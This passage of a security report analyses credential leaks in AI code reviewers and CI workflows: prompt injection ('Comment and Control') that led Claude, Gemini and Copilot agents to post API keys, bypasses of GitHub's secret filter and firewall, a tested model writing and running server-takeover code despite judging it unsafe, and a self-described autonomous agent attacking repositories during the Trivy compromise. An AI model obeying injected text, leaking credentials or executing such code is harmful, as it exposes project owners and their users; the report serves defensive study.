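Amiet only queried a couple of installations to confirm that the key worked, and listed the private repositories of CodeRabbit itself, which uses its own product. Going through every installation would have taken thousands of requests and might have used up the App's quota with GitHub, interrupting reviews for real customers. An attacker would have had less reason to hold back, but also no need to go through them all. GitHub lets an App look up an installation by the name of the organisation or user, so someone who wanted to plant malware in one popular library could have gone straight to it.

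The victims could have protected themselves only by removing the App or limiting which repositories it covered. Accepting pull requests only from their own staff would not have helped, because the malicious pull request was in the attacker's repository.

### Why short-lived tokens didn't help

A GitHub App gets its tokens in two steps. First, it writes a short request, called a JSON Web Token (JWT), and signs it with its private key. GitHub then checks the signature against the matching public key and, if the signature is valid, issues an installation token, which the App uses to read code or post comments.

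Amiet says the access token lasts at most 10 minutes, but it lasts one hour, according to GitHub's instructions for generating an installation token. The 10-minute limit applies to the signed request used to obtain the token, according to GitHub's *About JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)*. Amiet's sample code correctly sets the limit on the signed request, so he probably applied the number to the token by mistake.

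The correction means that someone who has stolen only a token has up to six times as long to use it. This hardly matters to someone with the private key, who can replace each token as it expires. Twenty-four tokens a day are enough to maintain access to one installation around the clock, and the App's owner must revoke the key manually.

When an App requests an installation token, it can also limit the token to named repositories and to some of the App's permissions. CodeRabbit could in principle have created a separate token for each review, limited to one repository and to reading code and writing comments. If RuboCop had run with such a token and no other credentials, Amiet would have gained access only to his own repository, which he already had. But these limits are optional, and whoever holds the private key decides whether to apply them. If the request names no limits, GitHub issues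 a token that covers everything the installation's owner granted.

The private key was therefore the real standing permission, and the hourly tokens made the arrangement look safer than it was. GitHub advises putting the key in a vault that signs requests without revealing the key. It also allows storing the key in an environment variable, but warns that an attacker who gets into the environment gains "persistent authentication" as the App. Wilcox (2026) writes that many teams skip the vault because tutorials and sample code usually show the simplest method, downloading the key and loading it into the program.

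A signing vault wouldn't have stopped Amiet's extension completely. If CodeRabbit's server had permission to request signatures from the vault, code running on that server could presumably have requested them too, but only while it was running there. Once CodeRabbit had stopped that code, the attacker would have been left with tokens that expired within the hour. A copied private key works from anywhere until its owner revokes it, which may not happen if the theft goes unnoticed.

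### CodeRabbit's repair

Amiet reported the flaw on January 24, 2025, and CodeRabbit replied the same day. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled RuboCop within one hour, replaced all the relevant credentials within three, and had RuboCop running inside the sandbox within 12. It then audited its other services and found none outside the sandbox. It also added automatic checks to stop anyone from deploying a service that bypasses the sandbox.

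The company reported these times, and Amiet's account is consistent with them. He also praises the response. Three hours is fast for replacing credentials to about a dozen services, but it was fast enough only because the person who found the flaw reported it. The agent in Microsoft's case got from a leaked secret to a vault in five minutes.

The headline of CodeRabbit's post states that no customer data was accessed, but the text states only that an investigation found no evidence of access, which is the safer claim to rely on. The post doesn't give the date when RuboCop first ran outside the sandbox, so readers can't tell how long the vulnerability existed before Amiet found it. The company calls running RuboCop outside the sandbox an oversight and takes full responsibility.

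Amiet doubts that blocking each route individually could stop dozens of scanners from running hostile code, since any update or new tool may open another. He recommends assuming that hostile code will run and keeping secrets out of its reach. The scanner should get only the files it needs, inherit no environment variables, and have either no internet access or access only to approved addresses. Even with the secrets present, cutting off the network would have made it much harder for Amiet's extension to send them out.

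According to CodeRabbit's *RuboCop*, the service now runs RuboCop in a locked-down sandbox with a configuration that CodeRabbit generates or wraps. It accepts 15 named extensions and skips RuboCop if a project's file includes anything else. As a result, even an honest team that wrote its own rules won't get RuboCop's warnings from CodeRabbit, though it can run those rules in its own workflow. CodeRabbit's *Our security posture* adds that the company has since set up alerts for unexpected network activity in its sandboxes and encrypts each customer's cached code with a separate key.

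The sandbox reduces what a scanner can reach. It does nothing to shrink the permissions of the App's private key, which have grown since.

### Qodo's administrator key

Before CodeRabbit, Amiet had examined a similar product, Qodo Merge. In August 2024 he described two flaws in its open-source version, one of which let a comment on a pull request change the tool's settings and expose a GitHub token with write access to the repository. Qodo responded by forbidding certain settings in comments and later expressed regret over how it had communicated with him. Amiet (2026) recounts in *How We Exploited Qodo* that he bypassed the list of forbidden settings, reported it, and then bypassed the extended list too. The underlying problem was that a configuration library could evaluate a setting's value as an expression, and blocking individual settings did not remove that ability.

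He then looked at Qodo Merge Pro, the hosted version, which had over 15,000 installations and also had write access to its customers' code. Like CodeRabbit, it read a configuration file from the repository under review. Amiet used the library's features in that file to make the service output its environment variables, which included a key for Amazon Web Services (AWS). The key belonged to a user named Administrator and had the AdministratorAccess policy, which grants access to every service and resource in the AWS account.

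A code reviewer might use a cloud service to store files or call a language model, but it is unlikely to need permission to delete every server in the account. The GitHub key was limited to the permissions on the App's list, whereas the AWS key could also open Amazon's store for secrets, which could expose credentials for other services.

Amiet reported this in April 2025. Qodo pushed a fix the next day and eventually turned off the feature that evaluated expressions. Amiet later found that the library could also load configuration files written in Python, which are programs, and he ran one on the production server. The environment variables he received contained the same AWS key, which still had administrator rights. Qodo hadn't replaced it in the roughly five months since the first report.

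After the second report, in September 2025, Qodo fixed the new flaw and finally replaced the key. CodeRabbit had replaced its key within three hours. This difference matters more than how fast either company fixed its code, because a code fix keeps others from reading the key but doesn't stop anyone who already has a copy from using it. Amiet adds that Qodo also needed to replace the other secrets this key gave access to.

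Qodo told Amiet that the AWS key was for a development environment that held no customer data. He answered with a list of servers and stored secrets from the account, several with "prod" in their names, and Qodo replied that someone had misnamed them. That may be true, but an outsider can't easily check it. Even so, the second flaw had let Amiet run code on the production server that handled customers' repositories, so an attacker could have read and changed customers' code without the AWS key.

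## AI security reviewers that leaked their own workflow credentials

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published three cases in which a language model followed a stranger's instructions and gave away credentials from the machine it was running on. CodeRabbit's model, by contrast, played no part in the leak of the company's key. Guan found the first case alone and worked on the other two with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. He called the attack "Comment and Control", after "command and control", the channel through which an attacker directs hijacked computers. In these cases the channel was GitHub, where the instructions arrived as text on a project's page and the credentials came back as a comment or a commit.

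### Three agents that read strangers' text

Claude Code Security Review is an Anthropic workflow that has Claude look for security flaws in pull requests. As Guan explains in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), the workflow copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt, set no limits on Claude's tools and passed along every environment variable. When Guan put instructions in a title, Claude carried them out, and the workflow posted the results on the pull request as a security finding. The results included the project's Anthropic API key and the job's GitHub token. The same output went into the workflow's log, which few maintainers check.

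Google's Gemini CLI Action responds to issues (the bug reports and requests that people file on a project). The researchers used only an issue's title and comments to get it to post its own Gemini API key as a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot agent writes a pull request for an issue that someone has assigned to it, so an attacker needs a maintainer to assign the issue. Guan hid his instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, and the maintainer saw an innocent request and assigned it. GitHub had added a filter that removes secrets from the environment of the agent's commands, a scanner that checks its commits for secrets, and a firewall that limits its outgoing connections. Guan got past all three. The filter didn't cover the agent's own processes on the same machine, and the firewall had to let the agent push code to GitHub, where the attacker could read it. Copilot's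 pull request contained four credentials: two GitHub tokens, a token for Copilot's API and a single-use value for the job.

Some of these credentials are more dangerous to leak than others. A job's GitHub token expires when the job ends, so someone who reads it in a comment may have only moments to use it. A model API key is usually a standing permission, and a thief can run up the owner's bill with it until the owner revokes it. Guan adds that any other secret the workflow could reach was exposed in the same way. For some projects, that would include the key for publishing releases.

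### Five permissions that had to coincide

*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger of combining outsiders' text in the prompt, credentials within reach, and an agent able to find and disclose them. Splitting this combination into five permissions makes it easier to see which ones a project could remove.

| Permission | Why a project grants it | Effect of removing it |
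|---|---|---|
| Anyone can submit text | Public projects want bug reports and contributions | Ends the attack, but also closes the project to outsiders |
| The text starts the agent | Maintainers want reviews without having to ask for them | Stops the Claude and Gemini cases; Copilot already waited for a person |
| The agent can run commands | It may need to inspect code or test a fix | Stops the commands that collected the credentials, if no other tool can read them |
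| The runner holds secrets | The agent needs a model key, and posting needs a GitHub token | Leaves nothing to leak |
| The agent can post in public | The review is a comment | Leaves the attacker nowhere to read the result, if the logs are private too |

Each of the five permissions exists for an ordinary reason. Completely removing any one of them would have prevented the leak, but some are much easier to remove completely than others.

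The attack on Claude's reviewer threatened only projects that had loosened GitHub's default of withholding secrets from forks, or that received the pull request from somewhere other than a fork. That default doesn't cover issues and comments, which start workflows with the repository's own rights. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in automated workflows, recommends letting only a project's members and owners start the agent. This would have stopped a stranger from triggering the Gemini workflow directly. But a maintainer can still start the agent on text they haven't fully seen, as in the Copilot case. Fendley and colleagues add that an attacker can edit the text after a maintainer has looked at it and before the agent reads it.

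An agent can also leak credentials when its commands are restricted. In one version of the Gemini workflow that Fendley and colleagues examined, the prompt labelled outsiders' text as untrusted and the agent could run only a short list of mostly harmless commands. Some of those commands could read credentials, however, and the workflow leaked them. Google has since fixed this flaw.

The best single thing to remove is probably the agent's access to secrets, since this protects them even if the model obeys the attacker and every other control fails. The standard step for copying a repository to the runner can leave the job's GitHub token in a file there. *GitInject* demonstrates an attack that got an agent to read that file in a workflow built on OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A Gemini workflow wasn't exposed because its owner had set the copying step not to save the token. That setting takes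 one line in the workflow file and doesn't affect a job that only reads code.

The model key is harder to protect because the agent needs it for every request. A company can keep the key in a separate program that forwards requests to the model, so the agent never holds it. The company can also use separate jobs for reading and writing. Neither measure makes the review trustworthy. *GitInject* notes that hostile text can target an agent's judgement instead of its credentials, and a reviewer with no secrets can still approve a bad change.

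### What the vendors repaired

Anthropic rated its case as critical. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), an article in The Register, Guan reported the flaw in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the same technique could expose credentials, and he showed that it could. In November the company paid him $100 and raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 on CVSS, the standard ten-point scale. It also blocked one command that Guan had used and added a warning to its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. Anthropic recommends that projects require a maintainer's approval before workflows run for outside contributors.

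Google accepted the report and paid $1,337. It fixed the problem by adding more warnings to the system prompt, according to an update from Guan in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The agent kept the same tools, so the fix depends on the model following the new warnings.

GitHub at first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that posed no significant risk, and said it couldn't reproduce the problem. Guan replied with an analysis of Copilot's own code, showing that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500 in March 2026. It called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict access further. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that GitHub's security roadmap from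 the same month includes narrower access to secrets and a firewall for outgoing connections from workflows.

None of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that lets users and scanners track a flaw. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the flaw. The companies didn't answer The Register's questions.

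Anthropic's warning is accurate, and it may be enough for a team that reviews only its own employees' code. But on a public project, a security reviewer is most useful for code from people the maintainers don't know, and the warning is against using it on that code. Blocking a single command is harder to defend. Guan says other commands would have the same effect, although SecurityWeek notes that he didn't attempt a full attack after the repair.

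Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of one prompt injection pattern across several vendors' agents. But in *PromptPwnd*, Rein Daelman of the security company Aikido says that Aikido was first to identify and disclose the pattern. He also says that it affected at least five Fortune 500 companies and that Google patched the Gemini CLI repository within four days of hearing about it. Google has now had to repair Gemini workflows several times.

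### Vulnerable workflows and real attacks

Fendley and colleagues built a program that finds and tests workflows that an outsider could hijack. It identified 4,174 hijackable workflows, about 3.7% of 112,568 GitHub workflows in active repositories. The hijackable workflows used 15 common building blocks, including official ones for Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The researchers ran the workflows in private copies with fake secrets, so the count includes workflows that may have held nothing worth stealing.

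The researchers describe nine of the GitHub cases in more detail. Six had warnings in the prompt, and three of those also had restrictions enforced in code, but the researchers extracted credentials in all nine. Because these are selected notable cases, they provide little evidence of how often such defences work in general, but they do show that the defences can fail.

Real attackers seem to be much rarer. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that people can't see but agents receive. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. One was a bug report filed with Gemini CLI in July 2026. It contained hidden text addressed to the project's agent for spotting duplicate issues, meant to make the agent expose the workflow's GitHub token. About a fifth of the attacks named the target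 agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied the project's workflow first.

When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, or about eight. No attack worked after they stripped out the HTML comments, which GitHub never displays. This study measured something different from the Johns Hopkins one, so its results, which look far more reassuring, aren't directly comparable. The Johns Hopkins program kept revising its text until an attack succeeded, as a determined attacker can, while the replay used only text that attackers had already written. The search also covered only hidden text, so it would have missed a visible attack like the one Guan put in a pull request's title.

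### Novee: reasonable steps that leak together

Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds AI agents for penetration testing, was due to present further findings at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He had tested the vendors' own repositories with the settings they ship by default. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he argues that prompt injection only delivered the attacks and that the flaws were in the scaffold, where one part approved an action and a later part relied on that approval in a different situation.

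In his simplest example, the scaffold approves a command because read-only commands seem harmless, then publishes the agent's output because publishing output is the workflow's purpose. If the command read a secret, the secret is now public, even though neither rule looks wrong on its own.

This is easy to miss because an agent can have far more routes from input to output than permissions. Suppose it can read from 12 places and write to 3: a comment, a log and a commit. Whoever sets it up makes 15 decisions but creates 36 routes (12 × 3). If one of the 12 places holds a secret and outsiders can see all 3 outputs, 3 of the routes leak it. Blocking comments leaves 2 of those routes open, but removing the secret closes all 3, as well as the route through any output added later.

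Meged says that after he reported a flaw in Claude Code, he could see from Anthropic's patch where the company now drew the line between safe and unsafe, so he knew where to look next. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes a first flaw that let a hidden instruction run code on the workflow's runner, and a later one that let an attacker send data out through requests to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the last round, Meged recovered secrets without writing anything, leaving a log entry, or connecting to a machine of his own. Each patch closed a hole, but the attacks that still worked were harder to notice.

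Meged credits Anthropic with dozens of checks, says its fixes weren't inadequate or lazy, and notes that it paid him in every round. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, Anthropic released several patches and this time assigned a CVE. Meged objects to paying for one bypass at a time because this suggests that each problem is closed even though the underlying weakness remains.

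Google gave the flaw in Gemini CLI the maximum severity of 10.0 and published an advisory. Meged had followed the settings that Google's documentation recommends for workflows that handle untrusted text. One of the restrictions in those settings didn't take effect when the command ran, and the agent could read credentials from the environment of the process that had started it. Google changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when it runs unsupervised, and called the change an "Update to the Trust Model". Meged prefers this label because it describes the problem as structural. However, his general argument fits this case less well, because failing to enforce a configured restriction is an ordinary bug, and checking that one control would have exposed it.

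In an OpenAI Codex workflow for finding duplicate issues, two agents ran one after the other in the same workspace, so the second could pick up instructions from a file left during the first run. Codex's sandbox protected a list of important locations, but the file's location was not on the list. SC Media says that the vendors issued fixes and eSecurity Planet says that all three released mitigations, but ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) says that Codex got no product update and requires changes to workflows. All three accounts could be true if OpenAI fixed its own workflow but anyone who had copied the old one still had to fix theirs. Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with configurations similar to those it attacked.

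Other researchers have found the same weakness between workflow steps. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a template from GitHub's official collection that asks a model to summarise each new issue. A later step inserts the summary into a command, so the workflow will run part of what the model writes even if the model has no permission to run commands. Removing an agent's command tool therefore doesn't help if a later step passes the agent's output to a command line.

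About two thirds of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo confirmed as meant for AI agents came from projects coordinating their own agents, which leave each other notes about who is doing what. This use grew fivefold in four months. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 such notes recording that someone had approved a change or bypassed a check. Anyone who can comment can write a similar note, and an agent that trusts the text without verifying who wrote it may skip the check. Stripping hidden comments would prevent this but also break the agents' coordination system.

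Meged proposes checking an input again when a step uses it, instead of relying on an earlier decision that it was safe. A team can start by tracing the agent's output through the workflow to find any later step with broader permissions.

### Two penetration tests from 2025

All of these agents were public products whose code or workflows outsiders could study. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. Neither test suggests that proprietary agents, which go through formal reviews before release, do better.

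The first agent helped developers fix bugs on GitHub. When a developer put a special tag on an issue, the agent copied the repository, looked for the cause and posted a suggested fix. If the developer had turned on editing, it could also propose the fix as a pull request. The testers had the source code and a separate copy of the system to attack, though they say a determined outsider could have carried out the attack without either.

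Someone who could only read a repository and open issues could influence the agent's repairs. When a bug report contradicted the code, the agent often relied on the report. A false error message could lead it to change its own copy of the code to match, and it then based its advice on the altered copy. The agent also gave detailed explanations when an attack failed, so an attacker could practise on their own repository before trying a valuable one.

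The developers had relied on the person applying the tag as a safeguard. They told the testers that by tagging an issue, users "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub shows people a formatted page and gives the agent the raw text, so the testers could hide instructions that even a developer who read the whole page would have approved without seeing. The testers didn't hide them in HTML comments, so removing comments wouldn't have been enough to stop the attack.

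The second safeguard was a list of approved commands and a list of forbidden options. Once a command's text matched the approved list, the software skipped the check for forbidden options. Two approved programs, both common tools for finding and editing files, could also start other programs through little-known features, which let the testers run whatever they liked on the agent's server. Guan's advice to list what an agent may use instead of what it may not is sound but incomplete. The developers in this test had such a list, and it failed because a program's name doesn't show everything the program can do.

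From the server, the testers could reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' repositories, an exposure similar to the one at CodeRabbit. The tested company's monitoring raised no alarm because it checked for suspicious outside addresses, and these commands came from a trusted internal service.

The second product let customers build chatbots and give them tools, including one that ran Python code. Its developers had kept restrictions light because they assumed customers would add their own before deploying a chatbot. When the testers asked for code that would give them control of the server, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also ran customers' code without involving the model. The server allowed unrestricted outgoing connections and held certificates and internal addresses that could help an attacker extend the attack.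 Some files remained after a session ended, and another customer might find them.

In February 2026, Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can operate a user's computer, to see whether practice had improved. It had many more controls than the two earlier products, including lists of approved users and tools and isolated containers for running commands. But by default its main session still ran outside the sandbox, with all of the user's privileges. Users can set rules at four levels, from the whole installation down to a single tool, and the order of precedence is complicated. A user can easily write a policy that passes OpenClaw's automatic audit but allows something they meant to forbid.

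## The Trivy compromise: a vulnerability scanner turned against its users

Nils Amiet reported the keys he found at CodeRabbit and Qodo. In February and March 2026, attackers took a similar key from Trivy and used it to steal credentials from Trivy's users. Trivy is a widely used open-source scanner from the company Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities, unsafe settings and exposed secrets. Many projects run it automatically whenever their code changes, often through trivy-action, a ready-made step that Aqua publishes for GitHub workflows. According to *20 Days Later*, an analysis by Proulx (2026) for the security company BoostSecurity, more than 10,000 workflows refer to this step.

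### The February theft

Aqua's automation ran under aqua-bot, a service account (an account for software instead of a person). At least 33 workflows used its personal access token, which could apparently write to repositories across the organisation. One vulnerable workflow, API Diff Check, used the `pull_request_target` trigger and ran outsiders' code with access to the project's secrets. Judging by its name, the job compared two versions of a program's interface, which shouldn't need write access to every repository the company has. BoostSecurity's tool had flagged a vulnerability in Trivy's workflows in November 2025, three months before the attack, though Proulx doesn't say whether anyone warned Aqua.

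Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says only that "attackers" extracted a privileged token in late February. Varun Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026) identifies the thief as a GitHub account with the same name as the paper. Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for GitHub workflows. He found that Trivy's workflow ran hackerbot-claw's code at 03:28 UTC on February 28. Nineteen minutes later, someone used the stolen token to post a message on Trivy's front page, announcing the leak and claiming to have revoked the token.

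The attacker also used the token to make the repository private, put an empty one in its place and delete every release from 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. A suspicious version of Trivy's code-editor extension appeared on the Open VSX marketplace. The blogger Robert reports that it carried a prompt injection aimed at AI agents on developers' computers and that the exposure lasted about 34 hours. He adds that a former Aqua employee revoked the token for publishing the extension. If that token was still tied to the former employee's account, it had remained valid after they left Aqua.

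Other researchers think someone else committed the theft earlier. Proulx dates it to February 27 and attributes it to the account MegaGame10418. Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz agrees in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), and labels the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy "FALSE". McCarthy quotes Aqua's post-mortem, which found that hackerbot-claw behaved differently from the other activity Aqua had inspected.

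The two versions are partly compatible. Trivy's logs show hackerbot-claw's code running in a vulnerable workflow, so hackerbot-claw may have stolen a token that MegaGame10418 already had. One person could also have run both accounts. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* links the two accounts and notes that MegaGame10418 had tried the same technique on a test repository a month earlier. The company found mixed evidence about whether that attempt was malicious.

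### How much of hackerbot-claw was AI

The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5", an Anthropic model. It said it worked from an index of 9 classes of vulnerability and 47 sub-patterns, and it asked for donations in cryptocurrency. Pillar Security lists the model as "claimed" and notes that a scheduled workflow published the results of each session on the account's profile. The workflow is good evidence that the account was automated, but it doesn't show that an AI model was involved, because an ordinary script can also publish results on a schedule.

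The attacks themselves are better evidence. Between February 21 and March 2, hackerbot-claw targeted at least seven repositories and adapted its method to each workflow, hiding its code in a script, a branch name or a file name. It made six attempts on one project over 18 hours, revising its approach until the last two worked. A language model could do all of this, but so could a person using one, and a person could keep up the average pace of one attempt every three hours.

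Datadog, one of the targets, calls the account an AI agent, while ramimac calls it an automated penetration testing bot. Cohen's (2026) description in *Hackerbot-Claw*, "autonomous or semi-autonomous", seems about right, because the pull requests and workflow logs record what the account did but not whether a person was choosing the targets. Its success rate is also uncertain. Sharma's article gives the number of compromised targets as four, five or six in different places, while Cohen confirms code execution in three.

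The account also attacked an AI reviewer in the ambient-code project. Claude Code reads a project's standing instructions from a file, and hackerbot-claw proposed a version of that file that told Claude to alter a page, commit the change and post a false approval. Any GitHub user could start the reviewer, which ran in a workflow that could write to the repository. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised both attempts and posted warnings instead. Sharma concludes that this was the only defence in the campaign that held, but he also describes a second defence, a scaffold that let Claude run only a few commands for reading pull requests and issues and for commenting. If the trick had worked, Claude could have posted the false approval but not changed the code.

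### How credential rotation left the attacker inside

Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1, replaced its credentials and cancelled the old ones. Proulx first wrote that the company had never replaced aqua-bot's token, then corrected himself. A scheduled job that relied on the token failed six times in a row from 06:08 UTC on February 28 and began working again at 18:06 on March 1. So the old token stopped working within about two and a half hours of the front-page message, and a new one was in place a day and a half later.

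The attacker still came back. Aqua later found that its rotation "was not fully comprehensive" and had left the attacker with working credentials. The official description in Debian's *CVE-2026-33634* adds that the rotation "was not atomic", meaning that Aqua didn't revoke all the old credentials at the same time. The rotation took a few days, and during that time the attacker could have used one valid token to steal the replacements for others.

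Suppose a team has two tokens, A and B, and each can read the place where the team stores new secrets. A thief has copied both. The team replaces A on Monday and B on Wednesday. On Tuesday, the thief uses the old B to read the new A. By Wednesday evening, the team has replaced the two tokens it knows were stolen, but the thief has the new A, which still works. To prevent this, the team has to revoke both old tokens before it creates either new one, and accept that its automation will fail in the meantime. The broader the tokens' permissions, the more automation fails, so teams have a reason to replace them one at a time.

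Nobody has shown that this is exactly what happened at Aqua. The official description says only that the attacker could have done it, and Proulx lists how the attacker regained access as an open question. He also identifies a credential that the company had missed, a key for signing Linux packages in use since 2019. The malicious build in March exposed that key too.

### A malicious release on March 19

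At 17:43 UTC on March 19, the attacker used aqua-bot to push a new tag, v0.69.4, to Trivy's repository. A tag is a name that points to a particular commit. Pushing a new version tag triggered Trivy's release workflow, which builds and publishes the software. The tagged commit contained a modified copy of that workflow, which added the attacker's code during the build. The workflow then logged in to three registries with Aqua's credentials and published the malicious release.

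The malicious commit never entered Trivy's main branch, as ramimac points out, so no one had to review or merge it. In effect, anyone who could create a tag could publish software to every Trivy user. Contrary to Proulx's first report, the package manager Homebrew distributed a clean program. It picked up the new version automatically, but it builds Trivy from the source files, which didn't contain the attacker's code.

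The attacker also redirected almost all the existing version tags of trivy-action to malicious commits. Proulx counts 75 of 76, while Aqua's account gives both "76 of 77" and 75, but they agree that only version 0.35.0 was not redirected. The attacker did the same to all seven tags of setup-trivy, a companion step that installs the scanner.

In trivy-action, the malicious code ran before the real scan, so users still saw the report they expected. An AI agent that called Trivy as a tool would have seen the same report. On GitHub's own Linux runners, any step can act as the machine's administrator without a password. The malware used this access to read the job's secrets from the memory of the program running the job, so it could take secrets meant for other steps. On companies' own runners, it searched more than 50 locations for cloud keys, passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials.

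The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that differed from Aqua's by two swapped letters. If that failed and the workflow had supplied a suitable GitHub token, the malware created a public repository in the victim's account and stored the encrypted data there.

Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* gives the period in which each component was dangerous.

| Component | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Duration |
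|---|---|---|---|
| trivy-action | March 19, 17:43 | March 20, 05:40 | About 12 hours |
| setup-trivy | March 19, 17:43 | March 19, 21:44 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | March 19, 18:22 | March 19, 21:42 | About 3 hours |
| Docker images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | March 22, 15:43 | March 23, 01:40 | About 10 hours |

According to Aqua's timeline, the team "identified and contained the attack" at about 20:38 on March 19, but the timeline's own exposure times contradict this. Sharma (2026), in *Trivy Compromised a Second Time*, was still warning readers on March 20 that trivy-action was compromised. Proulx puts the changes to setup-trivy after 22:00 on March 19, but according to the other accounts, Aqua's maintainers had already released a clean version by then.

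The token's broad permissions also helped the attacker slow the response. Users had been warning one another in Aqua's public discussion of the February theft, and the attacker used aqua-bot to delete that discussion. When someone opened a new one, 47 automated accounts filled it with generic praise within 12 seconds.

The third round, shown in the last row of the table, came on March 22. While Aqua was bringing in the incident-response company Sygnia, the attacker published two more malicious images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua acknowledged that the attacker had regained access after the first containment. It says its commercial products were unaffected because it builds them in a separate system with separate credentials and adopts new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review. Many users adopted new code without such a delay. Robert criticises the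 company for taking 13 days after the March 19 attack to publish a usefully detailed account.

### Why a version tag is a standing permission

A workflow that uses trivy-action usually refers to it by a version tag, such as 0.33.0. GitHub looks up the tag each time the workflow runs and downloads whatever code it points to at that moment, so the tag doesn't tie the workflow to one fixed piece of code. Anyone with write access to Aqua's repository can point the tag at different code.

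Users who name a tag let the supplier decide which code will run with their workflow's secrets from then on, without asking them again. This is a standing permission, although GitHub doesn't list it among the permissions it asks users to approve, and it passes to whoever takes over the supplier's account. The thief who controlled aqua-bot could use one write permission at Aqua to run code in more than 10,000 workflows belonging to other people.

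This arrangement is useful because suppliers can deliver a security fix by moving a tag. Users who had deliberately stayed on an older version were no safer, because the attacker pointed nearly every tag to the newest code with malware added. The attacker also copied the original authors, dates and messages into the new commits. A careful reader could have noticed that a commit dated 2021 followed one from March 2026, but few people would check the history of a version they had been using for years.

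GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags. Aqua suspects that the attacker published immutable releases after moving the tags, which would have locked the malicious versions in place. Aqua gives two different reasons why version 0.35.0 was not compromised. It writes in one passage that GitHub's immutable releases protected the version, and in another that the attacker left it alone because it already pointed to the commit that the malicious versions were based on.

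A workflow can instead name an exact commit, which no one can redirect, but automatic updates can restore others' permission to change what the workflow runs. The open-source project k8gb used Renovate, a bot that proposes newer versions of a project's components. Renovate proposed moving trivy-action to the compromised commit, and a workflow then ran it. Container images have movable tags too. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) lists "latest" among the affected tags, so people who requested the newest Trivy image rather than a specific version could have received the malware.

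### Counting the victims

StepSecurity found compromised runs in 45 of the 767 public repositories it analysed, or about 6%, according to a daily.dev summary of its post. Five of the 45 had exposed custom secrets, including keys for Amazon's cloud and for container registries. Sharma's March 20 post confirms compromised runs in several open-source projects but gives no total, so both figures come only from the summary. It also doesn't explain how StepSecurity chose the repositories.

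If the figures are right, most of the affected projects probably lost only the job's own short-lived GitHub token. That is reassuring for public projects, but private company workflows are more likely to hold keys to live systems. Outsiders can't count those workflows, and neither can Aqua, because it keeps no full record of who uses Trivy. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that a small number of the foundation's projects included the action in their workflows, but this doesn't establish that any of them lost a secret.

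The site ramimac summarises one case that Kudelski Security, Amiet's employer, investigated. Attackers tested stolen AWS keys with TruffleHog, a tool that scans for exposed credentials. They then surveyed all 29 of Amazon's cloud regions and scanned 24 storage areas, where investigators found five private keys in plain text. The stolen credential had full control over the account's users and roles, so the attackers could have created new users, but they didn't. The victim hadn't turned on detailed storage logging, which made it hard to tell what the attackers had copied.

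Aqua credits the security company Aikido with finding a worm that used stolen npm tokens to publish itself in more packages. A parallel attack hit a second scanner, KICS, which belongs to Checkmarx, as ramimac states. Aqua mistakenly describes KICS as its own product.

LiteLLM, which lets programs call many companies' language models through one interface, is among the victims on ramimac's list. NIST, the American standards agency that maintains a public database of vulnerabilities, links its record of the Trivy attack to LiteLLM's own incident report and to versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of the package. These records are strong evidence that LiteLLM was compromised in the same campaign. They are less clear about how the attackers got permission to publish those versions, so it is likely but unproven that the Trivy compromise led to the LiteLLM one.

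The malware was labelled "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", after a criminal group known for breaking into cloud systems. Aqua considers the attribution plausible but says the label could be a false flag. According to ramimac, police arrested two alleged members of the group in Perth in August 2026. The site's list of victims from the wider campaign also includes the password manager Bitwarden, the AI company Mistral and about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, but the attackers didn't necessarily reach every victim on the list through Trivy.

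None of the victims named there is an AI vulnerability-research system. This is weak evidence that no such system ran the malicious version, because most of these systems operate privately and few companies publish which tools their agents call.

### One token, every project: wfx-loot

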